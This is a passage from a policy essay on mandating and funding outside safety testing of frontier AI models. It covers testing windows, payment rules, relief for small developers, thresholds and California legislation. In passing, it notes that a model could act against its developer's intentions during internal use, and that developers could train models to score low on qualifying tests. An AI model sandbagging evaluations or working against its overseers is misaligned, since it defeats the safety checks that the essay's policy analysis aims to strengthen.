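As with a fee for each release, developers would have an incentive to present new models as updates. In the invented example, a 5-day window instead of a 20-day one saves the large developer $105 million. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the penalty must be at least $210 million to remove that incentive. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a penalty for developers that wrongly claim a model is outside the rules, but leaves the amount open. The regulator would do better to run the short qualifying tests itself and assign the window.

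### When the clock starts

A 20-day testing window is much less useful if the tester spends the first week waiting for a password. The FDA deals with a similar problem by first checking that an application is complete. For most new drugs, the ten-month review period starts only after the 60 days allowed for this check. If the company later submits a major amendment, the FDA can extend the review by three months.

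For an AI model, the clock could start when the tester confirms that it has working access to everything it needs, including the variants without safeguards, the documentation and an adequate usage limit. METR (2026) received several kinds of access for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without safety restrictions and the model's raw reasoning. The clock would stop during any failure on the developer's side. The developer would therefore bear the cost of a slow start it could have prevented, and at $5 million a day it would have good reason to be ready.

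Changes to the model are harder to handle. If every change restarted the testing period, a developer might avoid fixing a problem that the tester had found. If no change did, the developer could submit a harmless early version and then release a different one. The tester should get a few extra days to repeat the tests that a change affects, as SecureBio did when OpenAI replaced a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

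The regulator also needs to know which version the tester saw. Under annawang's proposal, the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If the weights change, so does the hash, and the auditor never has to hold a copy of the model. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model. The developer should register those as well, because a change to a safeguard's settings can make it fail even if the weights stay the same.

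OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5 and that its outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the final configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. AISI could not properly test these claims, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

### When time runs out

At present, a developer can usually launch on schedule even if it hasn't received a verdict. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing windows are short because the tests are voluntary. Setting a window in law would help with that, but the law also has to specify what happens if the window ends without a verdict.

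If the model can go on sale automatically when the testing window ends, a developer gains by answering questions slowly. If it can't go on sale until the tester has finished, a slow or overcautious tester can cost the developer $5 million a day without bearing any of the loss. The rule could therefore depend on who caused the delay. Delays caused by the developer would not count towards the window. If the tester was late, the regulator could grant one extension of five business days, which would cost the developer $35 million over seven calendar days, and then decide on the evidence available.

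The regulator could also allow a limited release, which lets the developer earn some money while testing continues. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). If the first customers brought in half of the extra profit, each day of waiting would cost $2.5 million instead of $5 million. A limited release is a poor choice when the danger is theft of the model or an attack by one of those customers. Officials who approve customers individually can also favour some over others.

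The drug studies also suggest not leaving everything to the final day. Testers should report serious problems as soon as they find them and give a preliminary report halfway through. The final report should list what the tester didn't have time to examine. A tester should also be able to reach no conclusion, as Apollo did, without the developer presenting that as a pass. The regulator would then have to treat the missing result as a reason for caution, especially if the unanswered question concerned a severe risk.

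### Testing during training

Much of the conflict over how long testing may take would disappear if testers started earlier. If they could do 15 of the 20 business days' work before training ended, only five days would remain for checking the final version, and the cost of delay would fall from $140 million to $35 million. Testers would also have time, which Apollo lacked, to build new experiments when the old ones stopped working.

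Safety is an even better reason to start early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a developer's staff could misuse a powerful model, thieves could steal it, and the model could act against the developer's intentions during internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The attack on Hugging Face supports this view because it happened during an internal test, so no testing window before a public launch would have prevented it.

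OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess its models during training. The announcement named no partner and set no terms of access, although the company was talking to METR and Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

Early testing gives more people access to a model that the developer has not finished securing, and testers may spend weeks on a version that changes before release. It could also cost more. If testing three checkpoints instead of one doubled the cost to $6 million, the time saved would still be worth far more to the large developer than the extra cost. The small one would pay an extra $3 million to avoid a delay that would cost it at most $525,000, so the rule shouldn't require every developer to test early.

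Delaying only the public release also carries a risk. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against it unless development and internal use slow down too. While the public waits, the developer can use the new model to help build the next one, and outsiders know less about what the company has. A 20-day testing window would add little to this gap between the company and the public, but a window of several months might add a lot.

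annawang's proposal is aimed at internal use. A developer could not use a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing its hash. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems appear only when models work for long periods or in large groups. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

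Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered stopping that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Letting training continue makes the wait much cheaper, but the developer may have a more capable version by the time testers finish with the old one. A sensible compromise for a first law would be to give testers access to the few most capable models during training, require a short wait before wide internal use, and reserve the last five business days before public release for checking the version that customers will get.

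## Protecting smaller developers and competition

A test campaign costs roughly the same whoever built the model. In the invented example, the $3 million bill is 0.03 per cent of the large developer's annual revenue and 6 per cent of the small one's. If each developer keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the bill takes 0.3 per cent of the large developer's yearly profit and 60 per cent of the small one's. A second release in the same year would leave the small developer operating at a loss.

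The fixed cost of testing, rather than the cost of delay, threatens small developers, because the cost of delay tends to grow with the business. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups without the capacity for even a light audit might not launch their products.

### Relief for small toymakers

The US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required companies that make or import children's products to have those products tested by an outside laboratory. A workshop that makes a few hundred wooden toys a year could not spread that cost over many sales, so Congress later added relief for small-batch manufacturers.

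The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* describes two groups of safety requirements. Group A covers hazards such as lead paint and small parts that a child could choke on, and every manufacturer must have these tested by an approved outside laboratory. For Group B, a registered small manufacturer can test the product itself, use a laboratory the Commission has not approved, or rely on a supplier's written assurance. The product must still meet every standard, and the manufacturer must certify that it does. The Commission can end this relief for any Group B requirement if it decides that full outside testing is reasonably necessary for health and safety.

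To qualify for 2026, a company must have sold no more than $1,480,296 of consumer products in 2025 and made no more than 7,500 units of the product. The revenue of companies under common control counts towards the limit, so a large manufacturer can't qualify through a small subsidiary. An importer qualifies only if the foreign factory is small too, according to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The revenue limit was $1 million in an early version of the terms, *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*.

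The two groups would suit AI quite well. Tests for help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks could go in Group A, which would apply to every developer. For less severe risks, a small developer could run its own tests and report the results. The limit on units wouldn't work for AI, though, because a single user of an obscure model could cause a disaster, whereas a toy that few children own can hurt only a few children.

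### Fee waivers for drugs and devices

The FDA waives or reduces its fees for small companies. According to FDA guidance, it waives the application fee for the first drug from a business with fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliates. That saves the company up to $4.6 million at current rates, but it pays in full for its next drug. Small medical device companies get a discount that lasts longer. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a fee of $636,732 for reviewing a new high-risk device in the 2027 financial year, and a quarter of that, $159,183, for a small business.

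According to FDA guidance, device makers with up to $100 million in sales can get reduced fees, those with up to $30 million can have their first major application free, and those with up to $1 million may avoid the annual registration fee. Fees jump at the $100 million limit, so a company whose sales grow from $99 million to $101 million pays $477,549 more for the same application. Adding a middle level doesn't remove such jumps. The annual programme fee for generic drug makers is $192,729 for a small firm, $770,916 for a medium one and $1,927,291 for a large one, according to RAPS, so a firm that moves up from small to medium pays $578,187 more a year.

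A small drug company that gets a fee waiver still has to pay for its own trials, which are the biggest cost. An AI rule would have the same weakness if it waived the regulator's fee but still made the developer pay the tester. Waiving charges for only the first testing campaign would not help for long, because developers often release several models a year.

A cap on the whole bill would work better. If no developer paid more than 1 per cent of its annual revenue for a testing campaign, the small developer would pay $500,000 instead of $3 million, and a pooled fund could cover the difference. The amount would rise steadily with revenue until a developer with $300 million paid the full price, so no company would face a sudden jump.

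Fee relief for small companies can also be used for purposes unrelated to their size. In November 2025, during talks on renewing the drug fees, the FDA proposed limiting the small-business waiver to applicants based in the United States, although foreign startups are no better able to pay than American ones.

### Devices withdrawn from Europe

Medical device certification in the European Union became more expensive under rules adopted in 2017. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that the rules had strengthened safety requirements and oversight, but that the costs of compliance were disproportionate and particularly affected small companies and makers of niche devices.

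*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* reports a survey of 35 companies that make digital health products. Eight of the 23 that had ever had more than one product had discontinued at least one because of the rules. Six of the 26 that had planned a launch had cancelled one. Ten of the 35 were at least considering closing down. The sample is small, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

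Large companies withdrew products too. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, a paper on orthopaedic implants, reports that DePuy, Stryker and Integra have taken their thumb, wrist and radial head (elbow) prostheses off the European market. These companies could easily have afforded the certificates. The paper puts the cost for each type of implant at about €80,000 initially and €25,000 a year, or roughly €205,000 over the five years before renewal. That adds about €4 to the cost of each unit if a company sells 10,000 a year, but €410 if it sells 100.

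The size of a product's market matters as well as the size of the company. A large AI developer might earn $2 million a year from a model specialised for a minor language or a narrow branch of chemistry. It would drop the model rather than spend $3 million on a test. Relief based only on the developer's revenue would not save that model, but a short, cheap set of qualifying tests could, if they showed that the model had no dangerous abilities.

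Nobody knows how many devices Europe has lost in total. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, note that the first database able to record what is on sale became mandatory only in May 2026. Their review suggests that heavy evidence requirements reduce the range of companies that can take part in a market more than they slow the market as a whole. It also describes a rule that AI regulators could copy from the start. From 2028, each notified body must publish the median cost and duration of its assessments every year. A small company could then compare prices before choosing a notified body, and a regulator could see whether costs were rising.

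### The price of going first

The first company to bring a new kind of product to a regulator often waits longest. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first medical device of a kind spent 34 per cent longer in approval, or 7.2 months, than the devices that followed it. Stern roughly calculated that a delay of that length costs more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found instead that the first company had an advantage with the regulator.

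Companies that go first probably wait longer for approval because neither they nor the regulator knows at first what evidence will be enough. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay makes smaller companies less likely to go first, and that Stern thinks publishing guidance sooner would remove some of the uncertainty.

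AI developers would face a similar problem. The first model with a new dangerous ability arrives before anyone has agreed how to test for it. Its developer has to wait while testers invent a method, which the next developer can then use. If the first test overran by the same 34 per cent, a window of 20 business days would become nearly 27.

The first companies to build an AI model with a new ability are usually the largest, because training the most capable models is so expensive. Smaller developers would mostly benefit from tests that a larger company had already waited for. But a large developer might prefer to let a rival go first, or might play down a new ability to avoid the extra scrutiny. Regulators can reduce both temptations by publishing their evidence requirements before any model has the ability.

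### Sharing the cost of safety data

Two older laws deal with the follower's advantage by making followers pay for data that someone else has produced.

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. Companies that register the same substance normally do so jointly. Before testing on vertebrate animals, a newcomer has to find out whether a suitable study already exists, and if one does, it must pay the owner a share of the cost instead of repeating the test. It pays only for data that its own registration requires, so a small importer that needs less data pays for fewer studies. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer use the study, and the owner can claim its share in a national court. After 12 years, other registrants can use a study summary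 for free.

American pesticide law, known as FIFRA, gives the first company more protection. For ten years after the first company registers a new active ingredient, others need its permission to rely on its data. After that, a competitor can cite the data if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator settles any dispute over the amount. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the first company submitted the data. A company that buys a registered pesticide and mixes it into its own product doesn't have to pay for that pesticide's safety data.

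AI developers could not share most test results in this way, because two companies' models can behave very differently, whereas a chemical is the same substance whichever factory makes it. They could share the method, including the tasks, the scoring software and the results of the human comparison group that worked without AI. In the invented budget, new tests cost $450,000 and the comparison group, half of the 100 participants, cost $75,000, so other campaigns could reuse $525,000 of material. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $105,000. The small developer's bill would fall from $3 million to $2.58 million, still more than 5 per cent of its revenue. Sharing would help, but not enough to replace the cap.

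The tester or the fund should hold the shared material, since a developer that bought access to the tasks could train its model on them. If a fund paid for a new test, it could reuse the test, and nobody would need an arbitrator.

The American exemption for companies that buy a registered pesticide may be the most useful part to copy. Many small AI companies build products on a large developer's model. If that model has been through a full testing campaign, the small company should pay only for tests of what it changed. The company would also have to show that the safeguards still work, because further training can weaken them.

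### Why developers don't all test voluntarily

Large developers can afford the tests, but competition gives them a reason to avoid testing. Suppose two large developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Testing costs $3 million and delays a release by 28 days. As in the earlier example, a developer that waits alone loses $140 million, of which $84 million goes to its rival. If both wait, no customers switch and each loses $56 million. Suppose also that each developer's test prevents accidents that would have cost A and B an average of $50 million each in lost public trust.

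The table shows each developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither testing. All the figures are invented.

| | B tests | B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A +41, B +41 | A −93, B +134 |
| **A doesn't test** | A +134, B −93 | A 0, B 0 |

If both developers test, each gains $100 million from avoided accidents and loses $59 million to the delay and the testing bill, for a net gain of $41 million. If only A tests, it gains $50 million from avoided accidents and loses $143 million, which is the same $59 million plus $84 million from customers who go to B. B gains that $84 million, and also gains $50 million from avoided accidents without paying for testing.

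Whatever B does, A is $93 million better off if it skips the test. The same is true for B, so neither tests and both get nothing, although each would prefer the result in the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a shorter test delayed the release by only three days, A would lose $18 million by testing alone, and would still test voluntarily if the benefit were even $20 million. This may be one reason testers have so often had days instead of weeks.

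A common mandate works by making it expensive to skip the test. For example, a developer might be certain to pay a $100 million penalty for releasing an untested model.

| | B tests | B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A +41, B +41 | A −93, B +34 |
| **A doesn't test** | A +34, B −93 | A −100, B −100 |

Testing is now the better choice for both A and B, whatever the other does. Each ends up with $41 million, and neither pays the penalty. The mandate gives them an outcome they wanted but could not reach separately. This works only if the expected penalty is more than $93 million. If the regulator caught only half of untested releases, the penalty would have to exceed $186 million.

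### Developers outside the rule

The mandate helps A and B only if their customers can't switch to another developer. Suppose a third developer, C, has a model that is just as good and doesn't have to test it. While A and B wait, C takes the customers that each would have lost by testing alone. A and B each lose $143 million and gain $100 million, which leaves each of them $43 million worse off than with no mandate, while C gains $168 million.

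That is an extreme case, because many business customers have contracts and would not switch to save four weeks. If only half of those customers moved to C and the rest waited, A and B would roughly break even.

Foreign companies and developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely to be in C's position. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release, and found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic about letting outsiders assess their models. Meta has since agreed to hire an auditor. Laws can also hinder testing across borders, since China restricts the transfer of important data abroad and American controls can block transactions that would give countries of concern access to AI technology.

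Product safety rules usually regulate products where they are sold instead of where they are made. An importer of toys, for example, has to certify them wherever they were made. An AI rule could likewise cover any developer that offers a model to customers in the country, and keep untested models off the market. This would work well on foreign companies that sell access to their models over the internet and want to keep their business customers.

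Open-weight models are harder to handle because the developer may be abroad and earn nothing from the downloads, and nobody can recall copies once they have spread. A rule could require cloud companies to host only tested models for paying customers. But if one host paid for a test, all its competitors would benefit for free, so the pooled fund should buy the test and recover the money through its ordinary levy. The rule can protect A and B from losing most of their commercial customers to C, but it can't remove the danger that C's model creates, because individuals could still run it untested on their own machines.

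### Does mandatory testing protect incumbents?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation that would require outside testing of frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. A large developer can pay a testing bill that would put a smaller rival out of business. It also has the staff to sit on the committees that write the standards, and it can book scarce testers months ahead.

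There is good evidence that approval costs hold back small companies. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. Companies produced more and better new technology in the relaxed categories, and the increase was largest among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Higher barriers therefore presumably keep small firms out. However, regulators had had years to learn about the risks of these devices, which is not true of a new frontier model.

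Testers also have something to gain. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others, has several co-authors who work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but lawmakers should also hear from the companies that would have to pay for the testing.

The main reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its full duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The small developer in the earlier example would have to grow tenfold to reach the revenue threshold. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a simpler report on each model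 and telling the state about critical safety incidents.

The politics of SB 53 don't fit the regulatory capture story very well either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists Anthropic among the supporters. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. Amendments made in response to opponents' concerns raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. If large companies had seen audits as a way to keep out competitors, their trade groups would have had reason to defend that requirement.

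Even with an exemption, small companies may have to buy tests if customers come to expect a test report from every developer. A company just below the exemption threshold will hesitate to grow past it. The exemption also doesn't stop the largest companies from shaping the content of the tests.

The capture objection is strongest when developers pay a flat fee for every model and choose their own testers, since both rules favour companies with money and connections. It is much weaker when developers pay in proportion to revenue and an independent body assigns the testers, because large developers then pay far more in total than small ones and can't choose who examines their models.

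### Thresholds by revenue, compute and capability

A threshold must be simple enough for a company to know whether the rule covers it, and hard to evade. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to work out which companies such laws should cover. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the answer will matter outside California.

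| Threshold | Main advantage | What it can miss | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Accountants already check it | A well-funded developer with a powerful model and few sales | Sell through a separate company, or give the model away and earn money from something else |
| Training compute | A developer can predict it before training starts | A small model with a dangerous speciality | Stop just below the line, or build on another company's model |
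| Capability | It is closest to the actual danger | Abilities that the qualifying tests don't cover | Run the tests badly, or train the model to do poorly on them |

Counting affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 and the toy rules do, blocks the simplest way around a revenue threshold. But a threshold based on the previous year's revenue is slow to catch a fast-growing company.

Compute thresholds work less well than they used to. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first stage of training and once by far the largest. Brundage and colleagues explain that two other uses of computing power have since become more important: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the power a model uses while it works on an answer. A developer can shift computing power to either of these and stay under a limit that counts only pre-training.

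Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by capability, as any general-purpose system whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold moves with the technology, but not always sensibly, since it would cover very few systems if progress slowed and a great many if progress sped up. It can also miss a model that does badly on general benchmarks but is very good at, say, designing proteins. They suggest separate thresholds for particular risks to cover such models, and think a technically expert regulator could quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches by mistake.

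Another problem with a capability threshold is that someone must test the model to find out whether it needs testing. The regulator should run these short qualifying tests itself, as it would when assigning a testing window. It could choose the scaffold, compare the scores with those of similar models, and look more closely at any model that scores suspiciously low.

SB 53's full duties apply only to developers that cross both of its thresholds, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. If crossing one threshold were enough, avoidance would be much harder, but the rule would also cover small companies with one powerful model and large companies with no dangerous models.

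Much of this difficulty comes from using one threshold for two decisions. Whether a model needs testing depends on how dangerous it might be, while the amount its developer should pay depends on what the developer can afford. A rule could require qualifying tests for models above a compute threshold. A specialist laboratory could also submit a model below the threshold, or the regulator could require one to be tested. The models' capabilities would then determine which of them need a full testing campaign, and a developer's revenue would affect only how much it pays. If the small developer produced a model with a dangerous ability, the model would get the same tests as the large developer's, and the small developer would pay no more than the $500,000 cap.

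Any threshold will soon need updating. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final version only the legislature can act on the recommendations. This protects developers from sudden changes, though it could leave the state applying an outdated threshold to a new generation of models. A legislature could instead let the regulator adjust the compute and capability thresholds within set limits, while keeping control of the revenue thresholds itself.

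## Writing the payment rule into law and checking that it works

Legislators have written a lot about which AI companies to regulate and what those companies must disclose, but very little about who pays for outside testing. Anyone drafting a payment rule can borrow some clauses from existing texts but will have to write most of it from scratch.

### Current laws and proposals compared

California passed two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risks (final text at GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. A state report published two months later, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further. According to the governor's news release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting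 even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

Federal policy is still voluntary. The June 2026 executive order on early access gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The six companies' agreement to hire auditors began as an accord signed at the White House in September. Dario Amodei's November outline for legislation would require outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training.

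| Law or proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who may see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, by implication, for its own tests; no stated charge for the European Commission's | The developer for its own tests, the Commission for the ones it orders | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| EU Code of Practice | No provision on fees, but some outside evaluators get free access | The developer | The AI Office gets a full report and the public a summary |
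| California SB 53 | No provision | The developer, if it uses one | The public gets a summary |
| California SB 813 | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | The developer, if it wants one | No provision |
| California AB 1405 | The developer may pay reasonable compensation | The developer, from the register | The developer |
| California's November 2026 report | Not among the listed recommendations | Not among the listed recommendations | Not among the listed recommendations |
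| US voluntary access framework | No published provision | The government tests the model itself | The government |
| White House accord | No provision | Each company | A committee of the company's board |
| Amodei's outline | Not among its main points | Not among its main points | Not among its main points |

Where a text has no provision on payment, the developer will usually pay, because it signs the contract.

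The EU AI Act comes closest to separating the tester from the developer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, which they can do themselves. But the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the developer has no say in whom it picks. The Commission will probably use this power for occasional investigations, so it won't replace routine testing before release. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

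SB 53 relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. A large developer must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

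### What California's two new laws leave open

SB 813 contains the clearest payment clause in the table. A verification organisation may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rules out the most blatant kind of bribe but doesn't address the tester's fear of losing the next contract.

The state agency could still address this in its criteria for designating verifiers, which it has until 1 January 2028 to write. The law lists only what the agency must consider "at a minimum", so the agency could limit the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from one developer, or require contracts that last for several releases. The governor has ordered the agency to speed up its work on both laws.

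A bigger gap is that the law does not require verifiers to report what they found, although each must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. Developers do not have to hire a verifier either. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but not to the state. The required contents are well chosen, though. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, the report must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access.

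California considered a stronger rule in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made developers hire an auditor every year and give the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

Both new laws became weaker as they went through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification would at first have been a defence in court for a developer whose model injured someone. Later, it would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit is just relevant evidence. This change was probably for the better because developers now have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but they also have less reason to hire one at all. The legislature also removed a power to charge verifiers fees to cover the regulator's costs.

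An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company a week after the audit ends.

Drafters should also be careful with AB 1405's definition of an audit, which covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition might not cover an attempt to get bomb-making instructions out of a new model. A payment rule for adversarial testing needs its own definition, or developers and testers will argue about whether the rule applies.

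These texts could have influence well beyond California. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would start by turning recent and pending state laws into national ones. If Congress copied SB 813's payment clause, it would endorse the developer-pays rule nationwide.

### The White House accord

The accord has four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies will set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

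Stan lists deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January for having minimum standards for the controls, so a company could hire its auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check it against. This order might work well if the auditor helps to make the standards stricter, but the auditor would then later be judging its own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

### A drafting checklist

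The table below lists the decisions as questions for a drafter. The last column gives answers for a hypothetical mandate, which mostly follows the arrangements that looked best in earlier sections.

| Decision | Question the clause must answer | Invented mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models need a full test campaign? | Those that the regulator's qualifying tests pick out |
| Costs | What counts as a cost of testing? | The tester's fee, model usage, security and back-checks |
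| Payer | Who gets the bill, and is there a limit? | The developer, up to 1 per cent of annual revenue; a fund supported by a levy pays the rest |
| Tester | Who chooses, and when can the developer object? | The regulator draws from qualified testers; the developer can object only over security or a conflict of interest |
| Route | Who pays the tester? | The fund, which also holds the developer's promised model usage |
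| Time | How long is the test, and when does it start? | 20 business days from the day the tester has working access |
| No verdict | What happens if time runs out? | If the tester is late, it gets one extension of five business days, and then the regulator decides |
| Results | Who gets the report, and when? | The regulator and the developer on the same day; the public gets a summary within 30 days of release |
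| Response | What must the developer do about a serious finding? | Answer it in writing before release |
| Checking | Who checks the tester? | A second tester repeats a fifth of the work; hiding a problem leads to a fine and possible loss of accreditation |
| Review | When can the terms change? | The regulator publishes figures every year and reviews the whole rule after three years |

The clauses on results and response are the easiest to forget because they have little to do with money, but they affect what the money buys. If the developer gets the report first, it can press the tester to soften the wording before the regulator sees it. Sending the report to both on the same day removes that opportunity and costs nothing.

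The public summary will have to leave out anything that could help an attacker. SB 813 has a good redaction clause that a drafter could copy. Under that clause, a verifier that removes material from its annual report must describe the kind of material and why it was removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### Changing one term at a time

Under the invented mandate, a testing campaign costs $3 million and repeating a fifth of it costs another $600,000. A 28-day delay costs the large developer $140 million, so its total cost is $143.6 million. The small developer pays the maximum of $500,000 for testing, and the fund pays the other $3.1 million. The delay costs the small developer $700,000, so its total cost is $1.2 million.

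Each row of the next table changes one term and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Cost to large developer | Cost to small developer | Fund's payment for small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $143.6 million | $1.2 million | $3.1 million |
| Remove the 1 per cent cap | $143.6 million | $4.3 million | Nothing |
| Remove back-checks | $143 million | $1.2 million | $2.5 million |
| Double the tester's budget and halve the time | $77.2 million | $850,000 | $6.7 million |
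| Let the developer choose the tester | $143.6 million | $1.2 million | $3.1 million |

Without the cap, testing one model would cost the small developer 8.6 per cent of its annual revenue. The developer might cancel the release, or try to keep the model's scores low in the qualifying tests.

Removing the back-checks cuts the large developer's total cost by only 0.4 per cent, and the tester could then skip part of the work with little chance of anyone finding out.

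Faster testing suits the large developer, but the fund would spend an extra $3.6 million to save the small one $350,000. The rule should therefore offer the faster test only to developers that pay the whole extra cost.

The last change could do the most damage, but a budget estimate for the law would not show it because it doesn't change what anyone pays. In the earlier example, letting the developer drop the tester raised the fine needed to keep the tester honest from $200,000 to $10 million. A legislator should still check whether an amendment with "no fiscal impact" changes who chooses the tester.

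The starting date of the testing period also affects who bears the loss from a delay. Under the invented mandate, the period starts when the tester has a working account, so if the large developer takes five business days to provide one, the delay costs it $35 million. If the period started when the contract was signed, the same delay would cost the developer nothing, and the tester would lose a quarter of its time.

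### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company employs the people who check its product on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it has long delegated some of the work. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has been able to approve parts of a design for the FAA. During the MAX's certification, Boeing chose and paid these employees, who reported to its managers, while the FAA supervised the unit. Under the older system, the FAA appointed such engineers itself and they reported directly to it.

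The MAX had new flight software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office in charge had fewer than 50 staff to supervise about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

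In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had not passed important information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

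Delegation was only part of the problem, since Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can deceive an outside tester too. An advisory committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that reviewed the certification system in January 2020 still supported delegation. No regulator could hire enough engineers to do without delegation, and the same may be true of AI regulators.

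Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the people Boeing selects, and Boeing's managers may not interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

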